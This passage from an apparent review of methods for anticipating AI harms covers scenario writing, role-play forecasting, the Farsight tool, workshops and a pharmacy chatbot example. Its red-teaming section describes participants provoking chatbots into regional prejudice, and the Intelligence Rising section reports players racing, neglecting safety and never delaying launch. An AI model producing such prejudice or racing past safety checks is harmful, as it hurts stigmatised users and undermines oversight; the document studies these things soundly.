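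Attitudes moved much less on science funding than on satellites. Ashkinaze and colleagues think people had firmer opinions about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage. A product team probably has firm opinions about its own chatbot, so a story might make a patient feel closer without changing the team's opinion of the launch. Even if a story does strengthen attitudes, that doesn't show whether the stronger attitudes are justified.

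Experience with a topic may also reduce the benefit. On science funding, people who said they knew little about it gained 0.55 in closeness over readers of the expert's story, while the others gained 0.16. On satellites, the gains were nearly equal, at 0.40 and 0.37. Professional risk assessors might gain less than the public, but the evidence is mixed.

Ashkinaze and colleagues measured closeness and attitudes right after the task, so nobody knows how long the changes last. They also tested the whole system at once, so the effect could have come from the personal details, the ready-made opening or the writing itself.

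### Feeling closer and noticing more

None of this shows that a story reveals new harms. Neither topic was an AI harm, and neither experiment counted the harms people could list. The satellite participants' answers about what had worked come closest to such a count. In about 35% of the substantive answers, participants mentioned everyday dependence on satellites, personal reliance or vulnerabilities they hadn't noticed. About a third of those answers were about card and phone payments. One participant wrote, "I realized that a lot of what I use works on these systems."

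Participants may have gotten the harms they described from the language model. It forecast the consequences for each participant before the writing began, and the suggestions they accepted supplied most of the physical detail, while the participants added feelings and a first-person point of view. Someone who found out that their card wouldn't work may have learned it from a suggestion. A plain list of services that depend on satellites might have taught them the same thing faster, but no group in the experiments received one.

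The complaints matter too, because a list of harms needs plausible entries with causes. In the satellite experiment, 29 of 78 substantive complaints were about implausibility, and one person called the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable." Others said the story showed their disrupted day without explaining how an attack had caused it or how policy could prevent it. In the science experiment, about 13% of the complaints came from people who had become absorbed in their own predicament and lost sight of funding as a policy issue. A pharmacy team absorbed in Denise's predicament might likewise write movingly about her fear and never ask which record was wrong.

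Feeling that a risk is close and noticing a new one can happen separately. Suppose "wrong warfarin dose" is already on a pharmacy's list of risks. A developer writes a scenario in which a patient named Denise takes a double dose and collapses on the stairs. The developer goes home shaken, and the harm feels much closer, but the list hasn't changed. Meanwhile, a colleague working through the HAZOP guidewords notes, without feeling much, that two patients share a name and birthday. A questionnaire about closeness would show an effect only for the developer, even though it was the colleague who found a new risk.

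Emotion researchers also treat psychological distance and concreteness separately. *Emotion Regulation by Psychological Distance and Level of Abstraction* pools 230 results on distance and 98 on abstract or concrete thinking. It starts from the hypothesis that the two affect the strength of a feeling differently, depending on the emotion.

An exercise that leaves a developer shaken may still have downstream utility, since a team that has known about a harm for months may finally fix it once it feels real. But participants in the satellite study only stated intentions, such as voting against a candidate who cut security funding, and people can hold strong intentions without acting on them.

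A story could also reveal harms without changing how distant they feel. Denise opens the app, reads her dose, gets a headache, reaches for the aspirin and asks about a refill. At each step the writer can ask what could go wrong, as reviewers do for each step of a process in a HAZOP. If that is how scenarios help, a bare timetable of Denise's day should work nearly as well as a moving account of it. If they help by making harms feel closer, they should help head office staff more than pharmacists who see patients every day, and should help more a year before the launch than a week before.

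The chain could test the part about time cheaply by telling half its staff that the chatbot launches next week and the other half that it launches next year, asking everyone what could go wrong, and having a panel count the harms it judges valid. With about 350 people, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.30 standard deviations. Detecting a difference of 0.08, like the one in the replication, would take nearly 5,000 people, and a difference that small probably wouldn't affect when the chain holds the exercise.

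## Imagining a role and acting it out

The product manager who describes Denise's Tuesday has to make up her thoughts as well as her medicines. A 30-year-old manager might have Denise open the app whenever she has a question, even though a 74-year-old woman might phone her daughter first. Feeling close to Denise won't help the manager notice a wrong guess, because nobody in the exercise can contradict it.

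People use "taking someone's role" for three activities. In role thinking, a person imagines what someone in another position would think or do, without acting it out. In a simulated interaction, several people act out their parts and respond to one another, so the person playing Denise has to deal with what the person playing the pharmacist says. The third is asking someone who is really in that position, as the chain could do with a person who takes warfarin. Writing Denise's Tuesday feels a little like acting, but it is closer to role thinking because nobody answers back.

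### Predicting decisions in a conflict

In 1999, New Zealand split what remained of its state electricity generator into three companies. Contact Energy, a private competitor, wanted to know beforehand how the new market would work, so its executives played the managers of the generating companies in a series of trading simulations. They behaved so differently from how they thought sensible managers would that they ignored the result. One of Contact's managers later said that the role-play had predicted what happened, and that ignoring it had come at some cost to the company.

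Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, tells this story and then reports a proper test. Green gave people disguised descriptions of six real conflicts and compared their forecasts with what the parties had decided. Some participants simply gave their opinion, which Green calls unaided judgement. Experts in game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, used any method they liked. Other participants acted out the roles of the people in the conflict, and their decision counted as the forecast. Unaided judgement was right 28% of the time, the game theorists 37% and the role-players 64%.

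*Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) added three conflicts to five of the earlier ones. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts. "Chance" is the expected score from picking at random from the list of possible decisions.

| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Simulated interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
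| Dutch artists' union and the government | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players and team owners | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Appliance maker and supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Takeover of a telephone company | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Managers and a steel investment | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| Employee and her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria over the Euphrates | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
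| Nurses and hospital management | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

Simulated interaction did best in every row, even though students played all the parts. Green had also asked 77 people, including academics, police educators and conflict managers, what they expected. Their median guess was 40% for student role-players and 50% for game theorists.

Green and Armstrong (2009), in *Role thinking*, tested the common advice to put yourself in the other person's shoes in a dispute, without acting out the roles. They asked 27 naval postgraduates, whom they counted as experts, and 103 second-year students to think about how the parties in nine conflicts would see the situation and then predict the decision. The experts were right 31% of the time and the students 33%, barely better than the 28% expected by chance. When groups acted out the same conflicts, 60% of their forecasts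 were correct.

### How far the forecasting results carry

Eight or nine conflicts is a small sample, even with many forecasts for each, and a researcher could have picked conflicts that happen to suit role-play. Critics of the 2002 study suggested that game theorists might do better with other types of dispute. Green therefore chose the three new conflicts to match the types that game theorists had written about. The game theorists improved to 39% on the new conflicts, but simulated interaction scored 63%.

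The researchers were also not neutral. Armstrong had used three of the original six conflicts in earlier research. He worked with Green on later studies and published a comment on the 2002 results, *Assessing Game Theory, Role Playing, and Unaided Judgment*. In it he argues that the biases in Green's design favoured game theory, so the real advantage of role-play is probably larger than Green reported. An outsider might have looked harder for biases that favoured role-play.

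Role-playing may have produced better forecasts partly because more people worked on each one. In the 2002 study, 933 people produced 158 role-play forecasts, or about six people for each, while 290 people produced 207 unaided forecasts. Pooling the unaided forecasts would not have closed the gap, because a majority of them were right in only two of the eight conflicts in the table. But six people discussing a conflict without taking parts might do better than six people forecasting separately, and comparing role-play with such groups would show how much the acting itself contributes.

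A bigger difficulty for anyone looking for harms is that Green's participants chose from a list of possible decisions, one of them correct. The chance scores imply that each list had between three and six options. The pharmacy's staff have no list, and their task is to write one. Green said the 2002 study did not examine whether the methods were good for generating ideas. A method could be very good for helping people pick the right outcome from a list but no better than a checklist for helping them think of it.

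The conflicts also had opposing sides whose decisions depended on each other. Some deployment harms share this feature. For example, a fraudster changes tactics when the chain adds a warning, and a clinic may stop sending updates if it thinks the chatbot makes it liable for errors. But Denise misreading her dose involves no such conflict, and these experiments give no reason to think that acting it out would reveal more than going through it step by step.

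Assigning a role can also distort how someone reads the facts. Green describes an experiment by Babcock and colleagues (1995) in which people estimated a fair judgement in a legal dispute. Half learned beforehand that they would represent the complainant, and half the defendant. Everyone then read the same material, but the two groups' estimates differed, each favouring its own side. In their study of checklists, Keil, Li and colleagues likewise considered that a software practitioner's role could change which risks that person sees.

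In a harm-finding exercise, this distortion may be partly useful, since an employee who plays a patients' lawyer will read the launch plan for weaknesses. But if the exercise has only one or two roles, the list of harms will reflect their interests. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) gives this as a reason for larger and more varied groups. Armstrong's *Role Playing* (2001) says players should be somewhat similar to the people they represent, though Green's students did well enough playing governments and company directors.

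### Guessing another person's mind

A scenario about Denise depends mostly on knowing what one person thinks or feels, which is different from predicting a group's decision. Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018), in *Perspective Mistaken*, tested whether imagining another person's viewpoint makes people more accurate about that person. Their tasks included reading emotions from faces, telling real smiles from fake ones, spotting lies, and predicting what a stranger or a spouse would like.

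When asked beforehand, most people expected that taking the other person's perspective would help. The experiments found no consistent benefit. If anything, it made people slightly less accurate overall, and it sometimes made them more confident. It did lead participants to rely less on their own views, but the views they used instead were no more accurate. In a final experiment, people who talked to the other person and asked about their opinions became more accurate, while people who only imagined those opinions did not.

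This is the strongest reason to distrust the thoughts that a product manager writes for Denise. The manager may correctly realise that Denise isn't a 30-year-old with a new phone, and then replace that picture with a stereotype of a confused old woman. The exercise can still be useful, because a harm list needs possibilities that are true of some patients, not an accurate portrait of one. If the manager imagines that Denise takes her old dose because she trusts the label on the bottle more than the app, some real patient probably does the same. But the manager can't know from imagining it how many patients do so, or what would change their minds.

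### What a user's viewpoint hides

Even an accurate account of a user's experience has gaps, since users see only part of the system. The survey about Waso shows some of these gaps. Li and colleagues gave each of the 960 participants one everyday situation. Half read only the situation and described something that could go wrong. The other half also read about a failure and judged how likely it was. Both groups then described a possible consequence.

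When people had to think of a failure themselves, 27.8% of their answers were about poor or unsatisfactory output and 26.7% were about made-up information. They rarely mentioned malicious use or the way developers collect and use data, although both are common in published incidents. In one situation, a bored user asks for the addresses of fun places nearby, and Li and colleagues had in mind a failure in which the reply contains a real person's name, email address and phone number. That failure harms someone outside the conversation, not the user.

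Li and colleagues suspect that their design contributed to this. Most of the situations put participants in the place of the user, which may have discouraged them from thinking of users as a source of harm. The ratings are consistent with this explanation. Participants tended to rate failures caused by how people use the chatbot, such as classmates handing in essays it had written, as more likely than other failures. So they recognised these failures easily when they read about them but seldom thought of them on their own. People who did not use generative AI were more likely to bring up data collection, and one of them called the technology a theft of intellectual property.

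The percentages overstate people's ignorance, however, because each participant had to name only one thing that could go wrong. Someone who wrote "it might make up facts" may also have known about stolen data and scams. The survey measures which failure comes to mind first. A pharmacy team given an hour would think of more failures, but it would probably start with the same ones.

Li and colleagues also conclude that scenarios bring out a wider range of risks than general questions do. When the survey first asked for opinions about AI's impact, people who mentioned risks most often named job losses (12.8% of answers), environmental damage (11.6%) and the loss of creativity or critical thinking (10.4%). After the scenarios, people also named physical injuries, financial losses and trouble at school or work. But the earlier question asked people to explain an opinion, and 42.9% of the answers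 were entirely positive, whereas the later one asked directly for a bad consequence. The 24 situations also guaranteed variety, since someone contesting a parking ticket will think of different consequences from someone with a sick dog. The survey didn't ask any group "What harms could a chatbot cause?" without a scenario, so it can't show that the scenarios broadened any one person's view.

Surprisingly, participants in each situation tended to name the same consequences whether or not they had read what went wrong. Someone cooking for a friend with a nut allergy can think of an injury without being told that the recipe contained nuts. With only about 20 people in each version of each situation, the study could easily have missed a modest difference. Still, the result suggests that much of the effect that designers of scenario exercises might credit to the assumed failure comes from the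 situation itself.

### Testing by people who live with the stereotype

Some harms are easier to recognise for people who have already encountered them elsewhere. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) studied 20 students and graduates of universities outside Seoul, whom many South Koreans regard as less able than people with degrees from the capital. Each participant spent up to 45 minutes red-teaming a chatbot (deliberately trying to make it misbehave so that its makers can fix the fault). They tried to elicit prejudice against their own group, most of them using ChatGPT.

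Participants judged 52 of their 82 attempts to find harmful replies successful. They objected to open insults and to replies that an outsider might have considered neutral. The most common fault, which they marked 35 times, was an assumption that regional universities are inferior. They marked another 27 cases in which the chatbot described discrimination as a fact of life without criticising it. Some replies advised graduates to overcome the prejudice by their own efforts, which participants considered harmful because it treated an injustice as a personal problem. That description of the harm is more specific than "bias" on a checklist, and it gives a developer something to change.

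Participants also learned about AI. Most had known little about its dangers beyond news reports of AI making up facts, and they were surprised at how readily the chatbots followed their lead in expressing prejudice. Several said they would now rely on AI less or be more careful with it. Fourteen of the 20 wanted more time, and most said they would take part again.

But the participants' distress rose during the session, on average by slightly more than the standard deviation of the individual changes, which is a large effect. Negative feelings rose by almost as much. Participants became more conscious of the stigma attached to their universities and thought less well of their group, though the latter result was barely statistically significant. Their personal self-esteem and positive feelings did not change reliably. Five of the 20 reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up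 support. One of them described a pounding heart, and others felt ashamed or feared for their future.

The chatbot's replies hurt partly because several participants took them as a summary of what society secretly believes. "It feels like the whole world is speaking to me," one said. Another never got a prejudiced reply but still felt ashamed at having to keep presenting regional students as inferior to provoke one.

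Kim and colleagues had no control group, so they can't tell how much of the distress came from the attack on the participants' own identity and how much from 45 tiring minutes of reading abuse. They tried to limit the harm by turning away seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, but they didn't follow up with participants later. They also had no outsiders do the same task, so the claim that insiders find harms that others miss rests on the participants' own accounts and on earlier research. In one study they cite, members of a stereotyped group rated the same conversations as more harmful than outsiders did. This shows that insiders judge severity differently, which is useful to know, but it doesn't show that they list more harms.

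### A game about the race to build AI

Strategy games add roles other than users and targets, such as governments and competing companies. In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the next decades of AI, players usually form four teams, two for governments (the United States and China) and two for technology companies. Each turn, the teams choose their policies and research without seeing the others' choices, and they can keep some of their own secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice.

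*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) presents three facilitators' reflections on 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. They report that company teams usually end up in a race, telling governments how important safety is while neglecting it in their own research. Government teams tend to react to problems after they appear. In quite a few games, the side losing the race attacked the leader to stop it from launching the most advanced AI. Good endings almost always required governments or companies to cooperate despite strong reasons to compete. In almost every game, the facilitator gave teams about to launch the most advanced AI the option to wait because of safety concerns, and none took it.

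This is weak evidence about the real world. The facilitators designed the game, ran it, decided the results of players' actions and wrote the paper. They acknowledge that they may have pushed the stories in particular directions. They had written records for only 17 of the 43 games. They had also swapped lessons with one another for years, so their agreement doesn't count as three independent opinions. Most players already knew or cared about AI risk.

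The rules also produce some of the findings. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game so that companies would race ahead and cause problems unless governments acted early, so when government teams lag behind, that result partly reflects the design. The same is true of the players' growing worry about catastrophes, since the game's technologies become more dangerous with each turn. The players' refusal to wait is a little harder to attribute to the design, because the rules allowed waiting and many players had a background in AI safety. But losing control of an AI system in a game has no real consequences for the players, and they may find waiting dull.

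The players' acting may be unreliable too. Facilitators noticed that players, mostly Americans and Europeans, were more comfortable playing Western leaders than Chinese ones, and that even American players found it hard to switch from a Democratic president to a Republican one. Green's results don't validate the game either, because those simulations each ended in one decision that the researcher could check, while Intelligence Rising covers many years and has no known outcome to check against. The pace of AI progress in the game did turn out to be closer to reality than the designers' own estimates, but only by accident, since they had made it faster than they expected in order to make an impression on the players.

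*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, an earlier paper on the same game, makes the more modest claim that such exercises bring up unlikely but serious events, and acknowledges that any given session may produce nothing new or relevant. On that view, a game suggests possibilities to investigate, and a company that wants to know whether its competitors would cut corners still has to look at what they do.

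### Denise imagined, played and consulted

The pharmacy chain could use role thinking first, because it costs almost nothing. Each member of the team writes an account of Denise's Tuesday. The team then lists every harm that comes up and marks each claim about what she thinks or wants as a guess. The team could turn these guesses into questions for real patients. It would also be less likely to put a vivid sentence about Denise's fear of computers into the plan as a fact about people over 70.

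A simulated interaction suits harms that depend on how people react to one another. Suppose one employee plays a criminal who sends Denise a message that seems to come from the chatbot and asks for her insurance number. Another plays Denise, and two more play a branch pharmacist and the chain's helpline. Denise is suspicious and rings the branch to check. The branch has instructions to send all questions about the chatbot to the helpline, which asks for her insurance number to confirm who she is. Denise can no longer tell the real request from the false one. The four players reach this outcome without a script, by each acting reasonably in their role.

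One run wouldn't be enough. In Green's experiments, single simulations were wrong 38% of the time, but combining the forecasts from several groups gave the right answer in seven of the eight conflicts. Ten runs with four players each would take 40 people, and the chain would learn most from the points where the runs differ. If Denise hands over her number in three runs and refuses in seven, the team learns which moment decides the outcome, but it can't conclude that 30% of patients would hand theirs over.

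Real patients can correct both exercises. Someone who takes warfarin may explain that she halves her tablets because her dose changes more often than her prescription, so an instruction to "take one tablet" could be wrong even when the record is right. But she can't report that the software confuses two patients with the same name, and if the team asks what worries her, she may name the faults she can see on the screen, as the survey participants did.

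The exercise needs more care when it involves patients who face stigma. The team has already listed the possibility that the chatbot treats someone who asks about methadone as an addict, and people who take methadone would be the best judges of which replies do that. But the chain shouldn't ask them to spend an hour provoking insults. Staff could produce the conversations, and the chain could then pay a few patients to mark what is wrong in them, letting them stop at any time and still receive full pay. Reading the replies could still hurt, and nobody has shown that it hurts less than provoking them. Kim and colleagues also suggest counting good replies as finds, which would give patients something to look for besides contempt and give developers examples to copy.

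The chain will be tempted to recruit all these patients through the app, because it has their details there. That would miss people who have never used the chatbot or have given up on it. The wife whose husband reads about her contraceptives through their shared login may never have opened the app herself.

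## Experiments on finding AI harms

Product teams think first about the people who use a product, so they easily forget others it affects, such as the wife who has never opened the app. In an experiment at Google, a software tool led staff to think about such people more often and list more harms than a checklist-style guide did. This comparison is close to the pharmacy chain's choice between a form and something more concrete.

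### Forty-two people at Google

The tool in *FARSIGHT* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) is for people who make AI applications by writing prompts, or plain-language instructions to a language model. Many of these people have no background in AI ethics. The researchers interviewed ten prompt writers while designing the tool, and none of the six without such expertise said they usually thought about harms while writing a prompt. Without a tool like this, many applications would therefore not be assessed for harms.

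Farsight runs inside the program where the user writes a prompt for an AI application. It compares the prompt with news reports in the AI Incident Database and shows similar cases. A language model generates possible uses of the application, including high-stakes uses and misuses, then lists people each use could affect and harms they could suffer. The user sees all this as a branching diagram and can edit, delete or add entries. A smaller version, Farsight Lite, keeps the incidents and suggested uses but leaves out the diagram and lists only one directly affected person for each use.

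The comparison document, called the Envisioning Guide, combined Microsoft's instructions for modelling harm with the Shelby taxonomy. It included instructions to describe the product's uses and consider how it could harm people who aren't customers. Farsight also directed attention to uses and affected people, but it did so with ready-made examples instead of instructions and categories.

The 42 participants included engineers, product managers, user researchers and linguists. Each did three tasks in the same order:

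1. For up to ten minutes, they listed harms that an AI email summariser could cause, without any help.
2. For up to 25 minutes, they listed harms for a classifier that detects toxic text, with Farsight, Farsight Lite or the guide (14 people each).
3. For up to ten minutes, they listed harms for an article summariser, again without help.

For every entry, participants had to state who would suffer and how. Twenty-eight participants then did a fourth task, about a maths tutor. Those who had used the guide switched to one of the Farsight versions, and the others switched to the guide.

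People wrote the first and third lists without help, so the difference between them shows whether they had learned something they could use on their own. The lists grew by an average of 2.42 harms after Farsight and 3.00 after Farsight Lite, and shrank by 0.14 after the guide. People also ended up with about four more harms while using the tools than while using the guide, but that result is less impressive because a language model wrote many of the entries and participants only had to pick the ones they agreed with and would report to colleagues.

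Wang and colleagues tested whether each group's change differed from zero, but not whether the changes differed between groups. This can mislead, because two changes of nearly the same size can fall on either side of the threshold for statistical significance. The missing test probably makes no difference here. The effect sizes imply that individual changes had a standard deviation of about two harms. If the guide group varied about as much, the gap of roughly 2.6 harms between Farsight and the guide is more than three times its standard error.

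The guide may have done badly because working through it tired people. Three people listed fewer harms after using it, and Wang and colleagues suspect fatigue. No group spent the middle 25 minutes simply thinking about harms, so nobody knows how much practice alone would have lengthened the lists. Such a group could have been hard to outperform, since the code reviewers did just as well with a plain reminder as with a checklist.

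### Ratings that barely agree

Longer lists of harms help only if the added harms are worth including. Seven people with experience in responsible AI, including four of the paper's authors, rated the 989 harms for likelihood and severity on four-point scales. Each harm received ratings from three of the seven, who did not know which tool the person who wrote it had used. Neither average likelihood nor average severity changed significantly in any group.

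If the ratings are sound, this result favors Farsight and adds the quality check that Mitchell and her colleagues left out in 1989.

But the raters barely agreed with one another. Their average kappa (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect) was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. For example, one participant wrote that a wrong summary might damage a journalist's reputation, and the three raters scored that harm 1, 4 and 3 for likelihood and 1, 3 and 4 for severity. If kappa stands for the reliability of one rater, the average of three has a reliability of only about 0.33 for likelihood and 0.23 for severity. That much noise could easily hide a real difference in quality between the tools, so the unchanged averages are weak evidence that quality held up.

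Wang and colleagues doubt that more or better raters would solve the problem, because people's backgrounds shape what they count as harm. They have a point about severity and about which harms belong on the list. Participants disagreed, for instance, about whether the maths tutor harms students who don't use it and feel left behind. Likelihood is different, because how often summaries damage journalists' reputations is a matter of fact. But the raters had only the feature's description and prompt to go on, and there were no later outcomes to check their ratings against.

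The counts may also be high because participants split one fault into several entries, as happened in the warfarin workshops. Each entry names a person and an injury, so a wrong summary that might mislead a student, embarrass a journalist and cost an investor money could become three entries. Several participants said they had adopted Farsight's approach of moving from uses to people to harms, which may produce more entries than starting from the fault. The extra entries can still be useful, because a developer who realises that investors rely on the summaries may test them on financial news.

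### From faults to people

Participants thought aloud while they worked, and the recordings suggest why their lists changed. At first, most started from the system's faults, such as a wrong summary or insecure data storage, much as a team does in an FMEA. After the second task, more people in all three groups started from who would use the feature and in what situation. This shift was largest with Farsight and smallest with the guide. "I was thinking more about people who were actually using the product," one participant said. Farsight also had the strongest influence on whether participants considered people affected indirectly and harms that lead to further harms.

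Farsight sometimes suggested that a human resources department might use the toxicity classifier to screen job applicants, which most participants had not expected. One reasoned that the classifier would wrongly reject more applicants from under-represented groups and so undo the company's efforts to hire them. Another combined two of the suggested uses, moderators looking for toxic posts and hate groups looking for recruits, and added that moderators might receive death threats.

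Farsight comes closer to testing concrete detail than any other ingredient, but it combined that detail with news reports, machine-written suggestions and a well-designed interface. The news reports probably contributed least. Participants rated them lower than the other features, partly because some had little to do with the prompt.

Farsight Lite is a rough test of what happens without the diagram. Its users' unaided lists grew at least as much as those of people using the full version. Wang and colleagues write that the full version was more effective on all measures, which doesn't fit this result. But the difference of 0.58 harms between the versions could easily be chance, and detecting it reliably would take more than 200 people in each group. If the diagram adds little, the pharmacy chain might get much of the benefit from a short list of specific uses, such as "a carer asks about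 someone else's tablets".

Nobody in the experiment took on a first-person role or explained a failure that had supposedly happened. Several participants said the hardest part was imagining how different people would use the technology, and some described this as difficulty putting themselves in someone else's shoes. A first-person exercise might help with that, but it might also lead people to imagine other users inaccurately, as people did when Eyal, Steffel and Epley asked them to guess what others thought.

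All the participants worked for one technology company, and they wrote their final unaided lists minutes after using the tool. Some also disliked the experience. One felt anxious about misuses that prompt writers could not prevent, and another warned that people have an "empathy quota" that a tool that offered no remedies might use up.

### Teams with an AI assistant

Farsight's users worked alone, but most companies assess products in groups. Govers and colleagues ran ten workshops with 54 people, who brainstormed the effects of either a companion chatbot or a system that helps allocate kidneys for transplant. Half the teams had an AI assistant that gave hints on request, grouped the team's sticky notes and looked up related incidents.

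The assisted teams listed 96 risks for the chatbot and 46 for the kidney system, compared with 80 and 42 for the unassisted teams. Five outside raters, screened for work in law or AI engineering, judged every risk. They rated the assisted teams' chatbot risks as more plausible (3.86 against 3.56 on a five-point scale) and more severe (3.56 against 3.30), but no more novel. For the kidney system, plausibility and severity hardly differed. Govers and colleagues suggest that current AI has less to offer where a task needs deep expertise. This may also matter for a chatbot that talks to people about warfarin.

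These raters agreed much better than Farsight's did. Their agreement was 0.71 on Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1 but can't be compared directly with kappa. With five raters, that corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.64 between two raters' rankings. The way the risks were written may have helped. In the earlier workshops that shaped the assistant, Govers and colleagues had told teams to describe each risk precisely enough for a developer to act on it, for example as "sycophantic relationships with the companion" rather than "mental health". If the later teams followed the same instructions, their entries would have been easier to judge than a remark about journalists' reputations.

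The small number of teams is a more serious weakness. Six workshops covered the chatbot, with and without AI, using three methods: Empathy Mapping, free-form brainstorming and the Futures Wheel. In a Futures Wheel, a team assumes the product has become common, asks what happens next, and then asks the same about each answer. The other four covered the kidney system, with and without AI, using only Empathy Mapping and the Futures Wheel. Each combination therefore had only one team, so a single well-informed or talkative team could produce any of these differences, and rating every idea five times doesn't solve that problem.

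On the chatbot, Empathy Mapping and the Futures Wheel did clearly better than free-form brainstorming, so Govers and colleagues dropped the free-form method for the kidney system. Each Empathy Mapping team chose one stakeholder it could relate to and one it could not, but described both from the outside. The Futures Wheel does not centre on a stakeholder. The advantage of the two structured methods over free-form brainstorming is therefore also weak evidence about the effect of viewpoint.

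Participants mostly turned to the AI assistant when they ran out of ideas or time. One admitted that the team became "less critical of what the tool said" under time pressure. Fewer than a quarter of the ideas came directly from the AI, though one participant worried that the AI's suggestions might have steered the team away from its own ideas.

Members of the assisted chatbot teams finished less anxious than those of the unassisted teams (1.77 against 2.47 on a five-point scale) and more willing to use the chatbot or recommend it to a friend (2.74 against 1.97), even though they had listed more risks. They had also listed more remedies (78 against 54). In the premortem experiments, too, confidence recovered after people proposed solutions. It is unknown whether the extra comfort was justified, because the teams only wrote their remedies on sticky notes and did not implement them.

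### Starting from someone else's list

*Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks* (Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia, 2026) reports an experiment in which 11 teams applied the Futures Wheel to a companion chatbot. The 40 participants were young, frequent chatbot users, mostly from non-Western backgrounds. Five teams started from risks that AI practitioners had written in earlier workshops. The other six started from the same number of risks written by language models, each of which played a stakeholder.

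The simulation began with a handful of roles, such as developer, end user and regulator, each played by a model. Each model named other people who influenced the chatbot or were affected by it, and these became new roles. Over several rounds, each model read the risks listed by the roles connected to it, then listed its own. For example, the model playing a parent listed unhealthy over-reliance on the chatbot, while the one playing a product manager listed incompatibility with existing infrastructure. The system then ranked the risks by which role raised them, giving most weight to roles that linked otherwise separate groups.

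The table gives the average number of risks per team.

| Ring of the Futures Wheel | Practitioners' list | Simulated stakeholders' list |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate consequences | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Consequences of those | 5.2 | 8.7 |
| Third-order consequences | 5.2 | 7.2 |
| Total | 15.6 | 21.1 |

The whole gain was in the outer rings, which hold the indirect consequences. Teams that started from the simulated stakeholders' list also named more socioeconomic and environmental harms (an average of 5.6 against 2.4), which developers' model cards rarely mention, but slightly fewer privacy and security harms (1.0 against 1.5). With five or six teams in each group, one team with ten extra risks would raise its group's average by about two. Zhou and colleagues compared the number and category of harms on the lists but not their plausibility, and third-order consequences are usually more speculative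 than immediate ones. The result is promising, but the longer lists may only reflect more speculation.

Zhou and colleagues also scored the simulated risks, but their method could not score a truly new risk. Five experts had rated 244 risks written by practitioners. The researchers matched the machine-written risks to similar ones on that list and evaluated only those with a match. The best arrangement of simulated stakeholders averaged 3.48 out of 5 for novelty, about 1.1 points more than a single language model, but every risk in that average resembled one that a practitioner had already thought of.

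As a rough measure of coverage, 108 of the 244 risks on the practitioners' list (44%) matched at least one machine-written risk.

Govers and colleagues found the opposite pattern in their workshops. People identified more systemic and longer-term risks, while the AI mostly identified faults in the model. The instructions may explain the difference, because Zhou's models each spoke for a particular stakeholder while the workshop assistant gave general help, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure. Neither study shows what would happen if the pharmacy chain's own staff took the roles.

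### Three risks each

Asking everyone to submit the same number of harms avoids much of the trouble with counting them. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PRIVY*, had 24 practitioners each name the three privacy risks they thought most important to mitigate. The practitioners worked on consumer AI products but were not privacy experts. They assessed either an assistant that summarises online meetings or a social-media feature that lets users choose a post's audience by describing it in ordinary words.

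Both groups described intended and unintended uses, worked out what the product would have to do and what data it would need, and then chose risks from a list of 12 types. Half of the practitioners filled in a template, and the other half also had suggestions from a language model. Thirteen privacy experts rated the results on a six-point scale without knowing which version the practitioners had used.

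The experts rated the assisted group's risks higher for relevance (5.09 against 4.06) and severity (5.46 against 4.49). These differences are large for a scale of this length, whereas Farsight's ratings were flat. The raters in this study were specialists judging risks in their own field, which probably made their scores more meaningful. The practitioners also submitted only their best three risks, while the Farsight ratings averaged whole lists, including the weak entries. However, part of the gain may come from better writing, because the experts also found the assisted group's descriptions clearer, and a risk can seem more relevant when it is well described.

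The practitioners rated their own remedies more favorably than the experts did. They considered them effective for 56 of the 72 risks (78%), while the experts' average rating for effectiveness was 3.86, between "slightly disagree" and "slightly agree".

All participants used some version of Privy, so the experiment measures the value of machine suggestions, not of the steps. But Lee and colleagues' interviews with 11 other practitioners suggest one reason developers' lists contain so little malicious use. One interviewee said that practitioners "don't really like assuming our user doing something pretty bad". Rao and colleagues had attributed the neglect to human behaviour being hard to predict. If reluctance also contributes, a form with a row for unintended uses might help, because developers would not have to raise suspicions about their customers unprompted.

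### Vignettes and written stories

AHA! uses a language model to write vignettes, which are short accounts of invented situations, each followed by a question. According to Wang and colleagues, its makers evaluated it by interviewing responsible AI researchers. Interviews can show whether experts find the examples of harm useful, but not whether people would have missed those harms without them.

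Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025), in *ECHO*, used second-person vignettes that put the reader in the role of a patient, a job applicant, a developer or an organisation. The participants were 251 students at two European universities, most of them in technical subjects. They first attended a one-hour lecture on bias and harm. Each student then read two vignettes about a biased AI system for diagnosing disease or hiring staff. In one vignette, the system treated age as a fixed sign of a risky pregnancy. After reading, the students ticked up to two harms on a list drawn from the Shelby taxonomy.

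This exercise gives readers concrete detail, a fault they must accept as given, and a role in the story. Every student received all three, so the study can't show what each one adds. A comparison group could have ticked the same list after reading only a sentence such as "the training data under-represent some patients". The list also couldn't capture harms that weren't on it, and Tantalaki and colleagues had removed harms to the social system because they are hard to trace to a single design decision.

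The harms people chose depended more on the setting than on the type of bias. For patients, damage to health and well-being was the most common choice, or tied for it, with all five types of bias, and between 47% and 80% of answers included it. For job applicants, people usually chose a lost opportunity. Tantalaki and colleagues ran eight tests of whether the type of bias changed which harms people chose. One test, on harms to groups of patients, gave a clear result (p = 0.001). Four others had p-values between 0.05 and 0.10, which they treat as tentative support.

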